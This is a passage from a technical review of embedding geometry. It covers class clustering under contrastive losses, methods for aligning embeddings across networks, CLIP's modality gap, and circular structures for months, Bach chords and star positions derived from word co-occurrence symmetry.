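The similarity between the two networks' embeddings increased with the number of classes. It was also higher at temperature 1 than at 0.5 or 0.1, in line with the theory, but it declined with much longer training. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti prove a lower bound on CKA during training, but note that the bound can become uninformative after the first few epochs of a large training run because small differences between the gradients may compound.

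The high CKA with NSCL is weaker evidence for class clusters than it seems, because a network can resemble an NSCL network without having collapsed classes. CKA is a cosine, so the label-free network's values of 0.87 with NSCL and 0.043 with SupCon imply that the NSCL and SupCon networks had a CKA of at most about 0.53 with each other. Both losses favour collapsed classes spaced as evenly as possible, so two networks close to their optima would have nearly identical tables of pairwise similarities. At least one was therefore far from its optimum, most likely the NSCL network, since SupCon pulls examples of the same class together directly.

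### The same theorem with shuffled labels

The bound in the loss theorem depends only on the number and size of the classes. Shuffling the labels of a balanced dataset with a thousand classes would leave the bound at 0.007, even though each "class" would then be a random mixture of cats, lorries and teapots. Luthra, Yang and Galanti present this as a strength because the result covers every possible labelling. But an embedding cannot collapse according to every labelling, and the theorem does not explain why it would collapse according to the real one.

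A low NSCL loss is not evidence of clustering. Consider 100 classes in 128 dimensions at temperature 1. If the two views of each image coincide and the images cover the sphere evenly regardless of class, the loss is only about 0.014 above its minimum, compared with about 1.01 if all images share a single point. An arrangement with no class structure therefore achieves almost 99% of the possible reduction from the single-point loss.

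The theorem does answer the objection that repulsion between examples of the same class should break classes apart. With many classes and a high temperature, this repulsion is too small a part of the loss to matter much, but something else must still bring the real classes together.

In practice, networks trained without labels separate real classes better than random ones. In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with VICReg, a label-free method that works without negative pairs. VICReg pulls the embeddings of two views of the same image together, keeps embeddings spread out along each coordinate and discourages correlations between coordinates. The researchers fitted linear probes to labels with varying amounts of randomness. The more random the labels, the less accurately the probes predicted them on new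 images, and the advantage of real labels grew as the networks trained.

The clusters also matched CIFAR-100's twenty broader groups, such as fish. Clustering by individual image was mostly complete early in training, but clustering by class kept improving until the end. Ben-Shaul and colleagues attribute much of the later improvement to the loss terms that keep the embeddings spread out, rather than to the term that pulls views of the same image together.

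### Overlapping views

One explanation is that different images of a class can produce nearly the same view. Tight crops of two different cars, for example, may both show only a tyre. The network gives the two crops almost the same embedding, and the loss pulls each crop towards the other views of its own car. The embeddings of the two cars therefore move closer together, although the loss never treats the cars as a pair.

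Zhang and colleagues use a graph in which two images are linked if they share a view. Two cars that don't share a view can still be connected through a chain of other cars. Suppose every class is connected in this way and no view changes its image's class. If all views of an image have the same embedding, then all images of a class must have the same embedding too. If the embeddings of an image's views are only within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, the class can spread out more as $\varepsilon$ and the length of the chains increase.

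Unlike the loss theorem, this explanation rightly does not apply to shuffled labels. Images in a random group of cats, lorries and teapots share few views with each other and many with images in other groups.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by varying how tightly they cropped CIFAR-10 images during training. To estimate overlap, they made 20 altered versions of each image and linked two images if a pretrained network gave sufficiently similar embeddings to any version of one and any version of the other.

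| Area kept by the crop | Overlap between images | Linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | Most images isolated | 25% |
| 8–100% | 96.4% of links within a class | 75% |
| 1–3% | 87.6% of links between classes | 29% |

With ten equal classes, about 90% of random links would join different classes, so the links from the smallest crops carry almost no information about class. The accuracies rise and fall as the theory predicts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across networks that were already trained, because Zhang and colleagues varied the crops directly. The links are less independent evidence, since the pretrained network used to measure similarity may already group images by class.

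The effect of overlap can be estimated without labels. The estimate starts from the share of views that lie closer to some view of another image than to the farthest view of their own image. Before training, this share keeps rising as crops become tighter, even after accuracy has begun to fall, because it includes overlap between different classes. A ratio based on how the share changes during training followed probe accuracy much better on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

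Overlap could also explain which classes become neighbours. Crops of cats and dogs may both show only fur, while crops of cats and lorries look alike less often, so cats should end up nearer to dogs than to lorries. The broader groups that Ben-Shaul and colleagues found are consistent with this.

### Limited capacity

Crops from two different photographs are almost never identical in every pixel. A flexible enough network could therefore distinguish two similar tyres and embed them in different places, as in the random arrangement of Zhang and colleagues. Overlap between crops brings photographs together only if the network gives similar crops similar embeddings. Even with almost no overlap, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, perhaps because image networks tend to embed similar pictures near each other anyway.

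According to a 2023 theorem by Parulekar and colleagues, which Luthra, Yang and Galanti summarise, classes cluster mainly because of the network's limits. The theorem assumes that the network is too simple to divide a natural cluster, such as images of cats, without also separating some image from its own altered views. The loss penalises that separation, so it is lowest when the cats stay together. This does not apply to a random group of images, because the network can separate a cat from a lorry without splitting the views of either.

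HaoChen and Ma obtained a related result the same year for a different contrastive loss, without requiring the views of a class to form a connected graph. The evidence for capacity is mostly theoretical so far, and it is hard to show that a large modern network satisfies the assumption. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the role of architecture more directly by comparing networks with weak and strong built-in assumptions under different kinds of alteration.

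The two explanations are compatible. Alterations determine which images the loss links indirectly, and the network's limits determine how similar two views must be for the link to have an effect. A theory that treats embeddings as free points leaves out both the alterations and the network's limits.

### Dense neighbourhoods in a loose class

If chains of shared views hold a class together, similar images may sit close together while the class as a whole is spread out. Suppose twelve cat images are embedded along an arc of the unit circle, 10 degrees apart. Adjacent images are 0.17 apart, but the two at the ends, separated by 110 degrees, are 1.64 apart. Every cat's nearest neighbour is a cat, yet a cat at one end may be closer to the lorry mean than to the cat mean. UMAP, which builds its plots from nearest neighbours, could still show the cats as one compact group.

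Consistent with this, views of one image were more tightly packed than images of one class in the CIFAR-100 network of Ben-Shaul and colleagues. Choosing the nearest mean identified which of 500 training images an altered view came from almost perfectly, but it identified the class of a training image only about 41% of the time.

Comparing linear probes with the nearest-mean rule gives further but less consistent evidence. If each class were a compact ball around its mean, the two should be about equally accurate. In the CIFAR-100 networks of Luthra, Mishra and Galanti, the probe was more accurate by 11.0 points after label-free training, 5.5 points after SupCon and 0.7 points after cross-entropy. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the probe's advantage was about 4 points after both label-free training and cross-entropy, so the shape of the classes also depends on the dataset.

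## The same clusters in different networks

Training the same network twice from different random weights usually gives the cat cluster different coordinates each time, even if its distances to the other clusters are nearly the same. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional embedding several times on MNIST's handwritten digits. Each run placed the digits differently, but distances between images stayed about the same, so one plot was roughly a rotated or mirrored copy of another. Finding a cluster again in a second network therefore requires either the rotation between the two embedding spaces or a description of the cluster that does not depend on rotation.

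### Recovering the rotation

Suppose a second network embeds the two cat photographs from the four-point example at $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.28,0.96)$ instead of $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$. The first photograph alone leaves two possibilities, because a rotation by 37 degrees and a reflection both take $(1,0)$ to $(0.8,0.6)$. The reflection would put the other cat at $(1,0)$, so the second photograph rules it out. With the embeddings as columns,

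$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.28\\0.6&0.96\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix also gives the positions of the lorries in the second network, although neither reference photograph shows a lorry. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ shared inputs are enough to determine the matrix if their embeddings are linearly independent.

The embeddings of two real networks never differ by an exact rotation, so the usual approach is to take many shared inputs, with embeddings $x_i$ and $y_i$, and choose the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimises $\sum_i\|y_i-Rx_i\|^2$. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its solution is $R=UV^\top$, where $USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $\sum_i y_ix_i^\top$.

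### Describing points by their similarities

Moschella and colleagues avoid computing the rotation by replacing each embedding with its cosine similarities to the embeddings of a fixed list of reference inputs. They call the result a relative representation. With the cat at $(1,0)$ and the lorry at $(-0.6,0.8)$ as references, the other cat becomes $(0.8,0)$ and the other lorry becomes $(-1,0.6)$. The rotated network gives the same numbers. Shifting all the embeddings would change these numbers, so the method requires both networks to centre their embeddings in a similar way.

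Moschella and colleagues tried this on FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors trained on different texts, with 300 random words as references. For about 20,000 shared words, the average cosine between a word's two vectors rose from 0.01 to 0.86. A word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself, but only about half of its ten nearest words were the same in both sets.

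They also trained classifiers on one network's relative representations and applied them to another network's without further training. The table gives F1 scores, for which 100 is perfect. In the first two rows, a classifier trained on English judges whether a review is positive. The last two rows use different versions of an image transformer.

| Task | Original network | Other network, raw embeddings | Other network, relative |
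|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews in Spanish | 90.1 | 43.7 | 82.8 |
| Reviews in Japanese | 90.1 | 48.7 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 91.9 | 6.2 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 78.9 | 0.1 | 44.7 |

Classifiers transferred between networks much better on CIFAR-100's broad groups than on ImageNet's thousand classes. Many ImageNet classes lie close together, so a small mismatch between two networks can change the predicted class. Accuracy dropped most for classifiers trained on a network with more embedding dimensions than reference inputs, which suggests that the reference inputs didn't capture some directions in the embedding space.

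### What equal predictions guarantee

Relative representations assume that two networks agree on angles. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a weaker guarantee for a large family of models, which includes ordinary classifiers and language models. These models compute

$$p(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector for each label or possible next word. Suppose two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and every label. If the embeddings and the label vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then $f(x)=Af'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$.

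The matrix $A$ need not be a rotation. Doubling the first coordinate of every embedding and halving the second leaves all probabilities unchanged if the label vectors' first coordinates are halved and their second coordinates doubled. The cat at $(0.8,0.6)$ and the lorry at $(-0.6,0.8)$, which were at a right angle, are then 151 degrees apart. Equal predictions therefore fix the angles between clusters only under further conditions, such as when a single network embeds both sides of each comparison, as in SimCLR. In that case $A$ must equal its inverse transpose, which makes it a rotation or reflection.

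The theorem's condition about spanning the space requires more labels than dimensions. Language models easily meet this requirement. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or parts of words). A ten-class classifier with 512-dimensional embeddings has too few labels, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Trained models never agree exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that close agreement guarantees much less about the similarity of two models' representations than exact agreement does. They measured agreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the first model's probabilities to the second's, weighted by the first's. Their construction permutes the clusters and the matching label vectors.

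In the earlier example of cats, dogs, lorries and ships, suppose the corners of the square are at distance 1 from the centre, with label vectors of length 10 pointing to them. A second model has the same square with dogs and lorries exchanged. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, but both models give the correct class a probability of 99.99% and differ only in their tiny probabilities for wrong classes. For a cat photograph, the first model gives dogs a probability of 1 in 22,000 and lorries 1 in 485 million, and the second reverses these. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0005, and it shrinks towards zero as the label vectors grow longer.

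The probabilities that indicate which classes are neighbours thus hardly affect the loss. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, that gives these small probabilities full weight. They prove that when two models are close by this measure, this does limit how far their embeddings can depart from a linear relation. On CIFAR-10, they found classifiers that performed similarly well but had substantially different embeddings. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar embeddings.

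### Translating text embeddings without pairs

All the methods so far need inputs that both networks have embedded. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that doesn't. It translates between text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for tasks such as search. It trains on a million embeddings from each model, with no passage embedded by both.

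For each model, a small network converts embeddings into a common space and another converts them back, with a shared network in between. Four kinds of loss train these parts:

- Additional networks try to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them. Others do the same in the common space.
- An embedding that goes into the common space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
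- So should an embedding translated into the other model's space and back.
- Inner products between translated embeddings should be consistent with those in the target space.

None of these losses specifies which passage corresponds to which. The translator has to rely on irregularities in the two clouds of points, such as a large cluster beside two small ones. It could not align identical clusters at the corners of a regular simplex, because every assignment of corners would fit equally well.

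Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. For pairs of models built on different pretrained networks, it was right for 82% to 100% of passages from the same source as the training data. An optimal transport algorithm, which looks for the best overall matching between two sets of points, did hardly better than chance on these pairs, even though it received embeddings of the same passages in both spaces.

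For three of the models, all built on the language model BERT, matching embeddings required no translation. When two of these models embedded the same passage, the raw embeddings had cosine similarities between 0.38 and 0.68, and the nearest candidate was almost always the correct match. This is probably because all three started from similar pretrained weights, and later training largely preserved the absolute directions.

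The score fell to between 1% and 60% for medical records, which are very different from the training passages. For one pair of models, it dropped from 84% to 1%, while the average cosine between a translation and its target only fell from 0.83 to 0.82. Medical records probably lie close together in the target space, so a translation can land in the right region and still be closer to hundreds of other records than to the correct one. A high cosine is therefore weak evidence that a translation is closest to the right text.

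Training was also unreliable. When Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators for a pair of unrelated models, only three reached 80% accuracy in the allotted time, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. Their main results come from the best of several runs with different starting points. Someone with no matching passages would need another way to recognise a good run.

Despite these limits, leaked embeddings can reveal private text. An existing text-recovery method reconstructed 50 corporate emails from their translated embeddings, and a language model classified up to 80% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the original.

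### Carrying concept labels between language models

If researchers have labelled the directions in one model, they can use an alignment to transfer those labels to another. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. The paper uses about 16,000 features from Google's Gemma 2 2B, each with an automatically generated description such as "chess-related terminology".

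Puri and colleagues ran 500,000 sentences through Gemma and a second model, recorded how strongly each feature or neuron responded to each sentence, and aligned the two tables with orthogonal Procrustes. A chess query has a 1 for the chess feature and a 0 for every other feature. The alignment turns this query into a direction in the second model.

The researchers tested the alignment by checking whether the translated direction picked out the same sentences as the original feature. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49 across several models, compared with 0.046 for a random ranking. In another test, they used example sentences for a concept to search for the matching neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and the correct neuron nearly always ranked first. This test favoured the method because it included only 454 neurons, all with reliable descriptions and matching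 example sentences.

The translated directions also influenced what the models wrote. Adding them at several layers of Llama increased the share of texts that mentioned the concept, closing 85% of the gap between the usual share and 100%, averaged over ten concepts. Random directions closed 1.6%. These figures use the best result from several steering strengths, and the score records only whether the topic appears. When Puri and colleagues steered a joke towards Reddit comments, the model repeated that it was not sure it understood the joke.

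Orthogonal Procrustes did much better than ordinary linear regression, but regression may do badly because it divides its weights among features that respond together. If so, the gap is little evidence that the models differ mainly by a rotation. Simple overfitting doesn't seem to explain regression's results, because it should have become less severe with more data, yet regression's score for finding neurons fell from 0.85 with 10,000 sentences to 0.03 with 500,000.

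### Do large models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some are trained on images and others on text, because they all model the same world. Jha and colleagues proposed a stronger version for networks with the same objective and type of data, in which the common structure is detailed enough for a translator to learn it without paired examples.

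The success of vec2vec supports the idea of a common structure, but it doesn't test whether models converge as they get larger. Most of the models had between 109 and 278 million parameters, and many such models learn from overlapping web text, which could make them alike whatever their size. The results of Puri and colleagues allow a rough comparison by size. Average precision was 0.36 for GPT-2, 0.39 to 0.42 for three Qwen models of increasing size, and 0.49 for two models with 8 billion parameters. However, it also varied from 0.38 to 0.49 across layers of a single Llama model, so the choice of layer could account for much of the trend.

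Performance may matter more than size for how similar networks are. Moschella and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks to classify scientific papers in a citation graph and compared each with one accurate reference network. The more accurate networks tended to have relative representations closer to the reference network's. This fits the idea that all good solutions are alike, but accurate classifiers would be more similar anyway because they must separate the same classes.

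Nielsen and colleagues raise the main theoretical objection, which is that two models can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still arrange their clusters differently. Reducing the loss therefore does not guarantee that their arrangements converge. If large networks do converge, something else must make one arrangement more likely, such as the architecture, the optimiser or the way similar inputs share features. The result for wider networks is consistent with this, though it comes from artificial data.

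### Images and captions in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains its image encoder and text encoder together, so their embeddings do not need to be aligned afterwards. Training with an InfoNCE loss teaches the encoders to match each image in a batch to its caption from among all the captions, and each caption to its image from among all the images. One would expect a photograph of a cat and the caption "a photo of a cat" to end up at nearly the same point.

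On 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, Jha and colleagues measured an average cosine of only 0.30 between an image and its caption. Yet the right image was among the 16 images nearest to its caption 75% of the time. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that two of the 512 coordinates were enough to separate all the images from all the captions with a straight line. This separation is known as the modality gap.

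The loss permits a gap because it depends only on how an image's similarities to different captions compare, and likewise for a caption's similarities to images. Suppose images and captions initially share a space, with embeddings $u_i$ and $w_j$ of length 1. Add one coordinate, set it to $a$ for every image and $-a$ for every caption, and shrink the rest so that all lengths stay 1. The cosine between an image and a caption becomes

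$$(1-a^2)\,u_i^\top w_j-a^2.$$

The constant $-a^2$ cancels in the softmax, and a lower temperature compensates for the factor $1-a^2$. With $a^2=0.35$, a temperature 35% lower gives exactly the same loss as with no gap. A perfectly matched image and caption have a cosine of 0.30, while two images with perpendicular $u_i$ have a cosine of 0.35, so an image is closer to an unrelated image than to its own caption.

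### Two explanations for the gap

This calculation shows that a gap can exist without raising the loss, but not why one appears. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which described the modality gap, traces it to the start of training. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and two encoders with different random weights have different cones. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature. If this is right, the gap should exist before the encoders are trained on any matched pairs.

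Levi and Gilboa argue that the gap is also useful. They examined embeddings before scaling to length 1 and found that images and captions each lie on a thin, tilted ellipsoidal shell that is not centred on the origin. The distance from the origin to the mean is 0.94 times the typical spread for images and 1.03 times for captions.

They attribute the offset to false negatives. A batch may contain several photographs of people skiing, and a caption for one may fit the others equally well, but the loss still pushes that caption away from the others. The penalty is smaller if the encoder makes common scenes like these moderately similar to many things. No position on a shell centred on the origin allows this, but on an offset shell, points near the mean direction are fairly similar to everything else, while points far from it are more distinctive. An everyday photograph may have an unusual caption,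 so images and captions need separate shells to adjust independently.

This predicts that common themes lie nearer the mean. To test this, Levi and Gilboa define an input's conformity as its average cosine similarity to all others of its kind, and report a correlation of 0.9998 between conformity and similarity to the mean. That correlation is weak support, because a vector's average cosine similarity to a set of vectors is always proportional to its cosine similarity to their mean after each is scaled to unit length. The correlation would be nearly as high whatever the frequencies of themes in the training data. Their examples are more informative. Photographs with high conformity show ordinary scenes, while those with low conformity show unusual people or objects.

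They also shifted all the image embeddings towards or away from the origin. Centring them lowered the loss for pairs that CLIP matched correctly but raised it for the others, and the total loss was lowest near the original position. The offset from the origin therefore helps CLIP as trained, but it may not be necessary, since the rest of the network had adapted to it and a new network trained without one might do as well.

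The two accounts are compatible because random weights could create the gap and false negatives could lead training to preserve it. Training encoders that start with overlapping cones, some on data with few false negatives and others on data with many, would help separate the two causes.

### Naming an image cluster by its nearest text

CLIP can name a cluster of images by embedding a list of candidate names and choosing the one with the highest cosine to the cluster's mean. A constant gap does not affect this choice. In the example with $a^2=0.35$, if the names "cat", "dog" and "lorry" had cosines of 1, 0.5 and 0 with a cat cluster before the gap, they would have cosines of 0.30, −0.03 and −0.35 after it, in the same order.

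The cosine values are harder to interpret, because 0.30 is typical of an image and its correct caption but would suggest a poor match between two images. Images and names should be ranked in separate lists of nearest neighbours, because images would tend to fill the top places in a combined list. One name always scores highest, even if none of the candidates fits, so its score has to be compared with the scores of clusters whose correct names are known.

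In real CLIP embeddings, the gap between image and text embeddings is not exactly constant. If common phrases lie near the mean of all captions, a vague name such as "a photo of an object" may be moderately similar to many clusters and score higher than a specific name that fits only slightly better than average. Subtracting the mean of a varied set of images from the cluster, and the mean of many captions from each name, would reduce this bias. It would also remove the offset that lowers CLIP's total loss, so it may not give better names and has to be tested on clusters of known content.

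## Months, chords and stars: positions predicted from text statistics

Language models place the twelve months on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle using only how often each pair of months appears together in ordinary text, before looking inside any network. These counts determine the relative distances between months and, unlike an image classifier's labels, also determine which ones are neighbours.

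### Counting which words appear together

A word-embedding model such as word2vec gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Training pulls together the vectors of words that often appear near each other and pushes other pairs apart, so the model learns only from pairs of words.

Take all pairs of words that lie within a few words of each other in a large body of text. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a random pair consists of words $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ be the overall frequency of word $i$. If words were scattered at random, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

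$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry is 0 if the pair appears together as often as expected by chance, 1 if it appears three times as often as that, and −1 if it appears a third as often. All entries lie between −2 and 2, and those not near these limits are close to $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, which linguists call pointwise mutual information.

Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese showed in 2025 that training word2vec approximately amounts to choosing a matrix $W$, with one row per word, that minimises $\|WW^\top-M\|^2$. Since $WW^\top$ is the Gram matrix of the embeddings, training moves the inner product of each pair of word vectors toward that pair's entry in $M$.

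An exact match is usually impossible, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of words and the vectors have far fewer dimensions. The best approximation comes from the eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that multiplication by $M$ only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Those with the largest eigenvalues describe the strongest patterns in the table. If $v_1,v_2,\dots$ are the leading eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are their positive eigenvalues, the best embedding of word $i$ is

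$$\big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_2(i),\ \dots\big).$$

As with other losses built from inner products, the text determines this arrangement only up to rotation and reflection.

### From equal intervals to a circle

Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February, for example, have the same entry as June and July. Number the months from 0 to 11 and write $C(a)$ for the entry of two months that are $a$ months apart. Now take a wave with $k$ cycles per year, $\cos(2\pi kj/12)$ for month $j$, and multiply it by the table of months:

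$$\sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi k(j+a)}{12}=\Big[\sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12}.$$

The sums run over the twelve possible intervals. Expanding the cosine on the left also produces sine terms, but these cancel because each interval has the same entry forwards and backwards. The result is the original wave times the number in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and that number is its eigenvalue.

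The same calculation for the sine wave gives the same eigenvalue. With $k=1$, the two waves give month $j$ the coordinates $\cos(2\pi j/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi j/12)$, multiplied by a common factor. The twelve months therefore lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart.

The waves with $k=2$ add a second circle in two more dimensions. The months go around this circle twice a year, so January and July coincide there. At higher $k$, they go around more times a year. In a three-dimensional plot, these waves appear as ripples that bend the main circle into a saddle shape, like a Pringle crisp.

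The size of each circle depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls as the interval grows. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay fits the months well. They set the length of a year to 2 and call the decay length $\sigma$. In the limit of many evenly spaced points, the amplitude of wave $k$ is

$$a_k=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2k^2}}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, which is half a year, $a_1=\sqrt{2/10.87}\approx0.43$ and $a_2=\sqrt{2/40.48}\approx0.22$, so the first ripple is about half the size of the main circle. The exact formula for twelve points gives 0.43 and 0.23.

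As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the entries between different months vanish, all the waves become equally large, and the months move to the corners of a regular simplex, as unrelated classes do. The circle and the simplex are therefore opposite extremes of one family of arrangements, controlled by $\sigma$.

Historical years do not wrap around, so their curve stays open, and its waves do not complete a whole number of cycles. Places on a map vary in two directions, so for the 48 contiguous US states the calculation gives a curved sheet, whose leading coordinates change slowly from one region to the next.

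### Wikipedia and Gemma

To test the predictions, Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words and a window of 16 words on either side. They estimated $\sigma$ from the counts and compared the predicted curves with embeddings of the months and of the years 1700 to 2020. The predicted plots and Gram matrices closely match those of the embeddings.

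"May" sits away from its place on the circle, perhaps because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when computing the plot's axes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, possibly because Wikipedia covers them far more heavily than other periods. The formula tends to get the overall size of the arrangement wrong, although the relative sizes and frequencies of the waves fit.

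These embeddings were calculated from the eigenvectors of $M$, without running word2vec. The match therefore confirms that co-occurrence in real text has the assumed symmetry, but the link to word2vec training depends on the 2025 result.

Language models are a harder test because their embeddings depend on context. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B sentences such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its residual stream at the last word. The months again formed a circle. "May" was out of place when the model received the word alone, but in a sentence that identified it as a month, it moved towards its place over the layers. Years that share their last digits had unusually similar embeddings, probably because Gemma splits numbers into single digits.

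The proof applies to word embeddings. No theorem covers Gemma, so the agreement there is an empirical finding. One possible reason is that language models learn which pairs of words go together before they learn more complex patterns, as several earlier studies found.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from sentences that mention two months. They simulated removing those sentences by setting the table entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. When they recalculated the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the original entries.

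The information is still present in how the months co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" show the opposite pattern. December and January therefore have similar co-occurrence statistics with thousands of other words, and an embedding with limited dimensions has to place them close together to fit those statistics.

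The deletion has so little effect because it is small compared with the eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern. It changes 144 entries, each by at most 2, so it cannot shift any eigenvalue by more than 24. The seasonal pattern's eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so in a large enough vocabulary the deletion barely changes the leading eigenvectors. An embedding with as many dimensions as words, however, could reproduce the zeros exactly.

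A test with a much smaller table supports this explanation. Karkada and colleagues recovered the months' order using only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with all entries between months still set to zero. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not recover the order. The researchers chose the seasonal words by how strongly their embeddings varied with those of the months, so the test shows that a few such words are enough, but not how common they are.

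Deleting sentences from the text would be a harsher test than editing the table, because it would also remove the months' links to other words in those sentences. For example, a sentence about a ski season "from December to March" links both months to "ski". Even so, the result suggests that filtering out direct statements about a relation may not remove it from the embeddings.

### Bach's chords

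The months are one example of a symmetry, a way of exchanging words that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result to many other symmetries. Each symmetry has its own basic patterns, called irreducible representations, which take the place of the sine and cosine waves. If the table has a given symmetry, these patterns supply the coordinates of the embeddings.

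Storan and colleagues first repeated the months test on a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. The average entry for each interval explained 87% of the variation between pairs of months. After they rotated the two predicted circles to fit the embeddings, the mean cosine between a month's predicted and actual position was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names.

Their new example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Two operations from music theory, transposition and inversion, should preserve how chords relate to one another. Transposition moves every chord up or down by the same number of semitones. Inversion turns each chord's intervals upside down, which swaps major and minor.

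A table of 24 chords has 300 independent entries, but only 19 if it has both symmetries. Averaging Bach's table down to these 19 values captured 82% of its variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The symmetric version also predicted held-out chorales about as well as the full table did, and needed fewer chorales to do so.

The theory places the major chords on one circle and the minor chords on another of the same size, in the same plane. In the strongest pattern, going up a semitone moves a chord 150 degrees around its circle. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart, such as C and G, are therefore neighbours, as in the circle of fifths that musicians use.

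The mean cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.98 in this plane, and 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two. These embeddings are again eigenvectors of the table, so the table's symmetry largely explains the high values. The same circle appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91. This result is weaker evidence that positions can be predicted from data, because Storan and colleagues estimated the size and offset of the circles from ChordBERT's own embeddings.

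### A rippled sphere of stars

The night sky is a case with a continuous symmetry. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters on 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "the closest constellation to X is". For each model, they then fitted a linear regression to predict the objects' true positions in the sky from the leading principal components, the directions in which the model's embeddings vary most.

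In six of the models, the regression explained up to 65–85% of the variation in position for objects left out of the fit, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. The signal was much weaker when the sentences were about other topics, such as a star's age or name. Berdnikov and Liokumovich ruled out a flat star chart, described the arrangement as a sphere, and asked whether co-occurrence in text could explain it.

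Storan and colleagues argue that it can, but that the arrangement is more complex than a sphere. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the coordinates are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere. The three harmonics of degree 1 are an object's ordinary coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$, which form the sphere. The five of degree 2 include products such as $xy$ and add the first ripples to the sphere. They give opposite points in the sky the same position, just as the second circle of months puts January and July in the same place.

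In the released data from Berdnikov and Liokumovich, five of the seven models had harmonics of degree 1, 2 and 3 in that order. For Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), degree 1 filled the first four principal components instead of three, because one of the four mainly separated stars from constellations. The correction applies to the overall shape and does not contradict the finding that a linear regression can recover an object's position.

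Storan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the text of four astronomy guides, which total 131,000 words. The table gives the mean cosine between predicted and actual positions after the best rotation, with the result for shuffled objects in brackets.

| Embeddings | Degree 1 | Degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four astronomy guides | 0.55 (0.22) | 0.39 (0.27) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.92 (0.12) | 0.73 (0.17) |

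The evidence from the guides is modest. For degree 2, the real score was 0.39, only slightly above the 0.35 that 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The researchers also chose the guides from 24 books because objects close together in the sky tended to appear together in their text, and this selection favours the result. Four books passed that test, while about one in 24 would pass such a test by chance.

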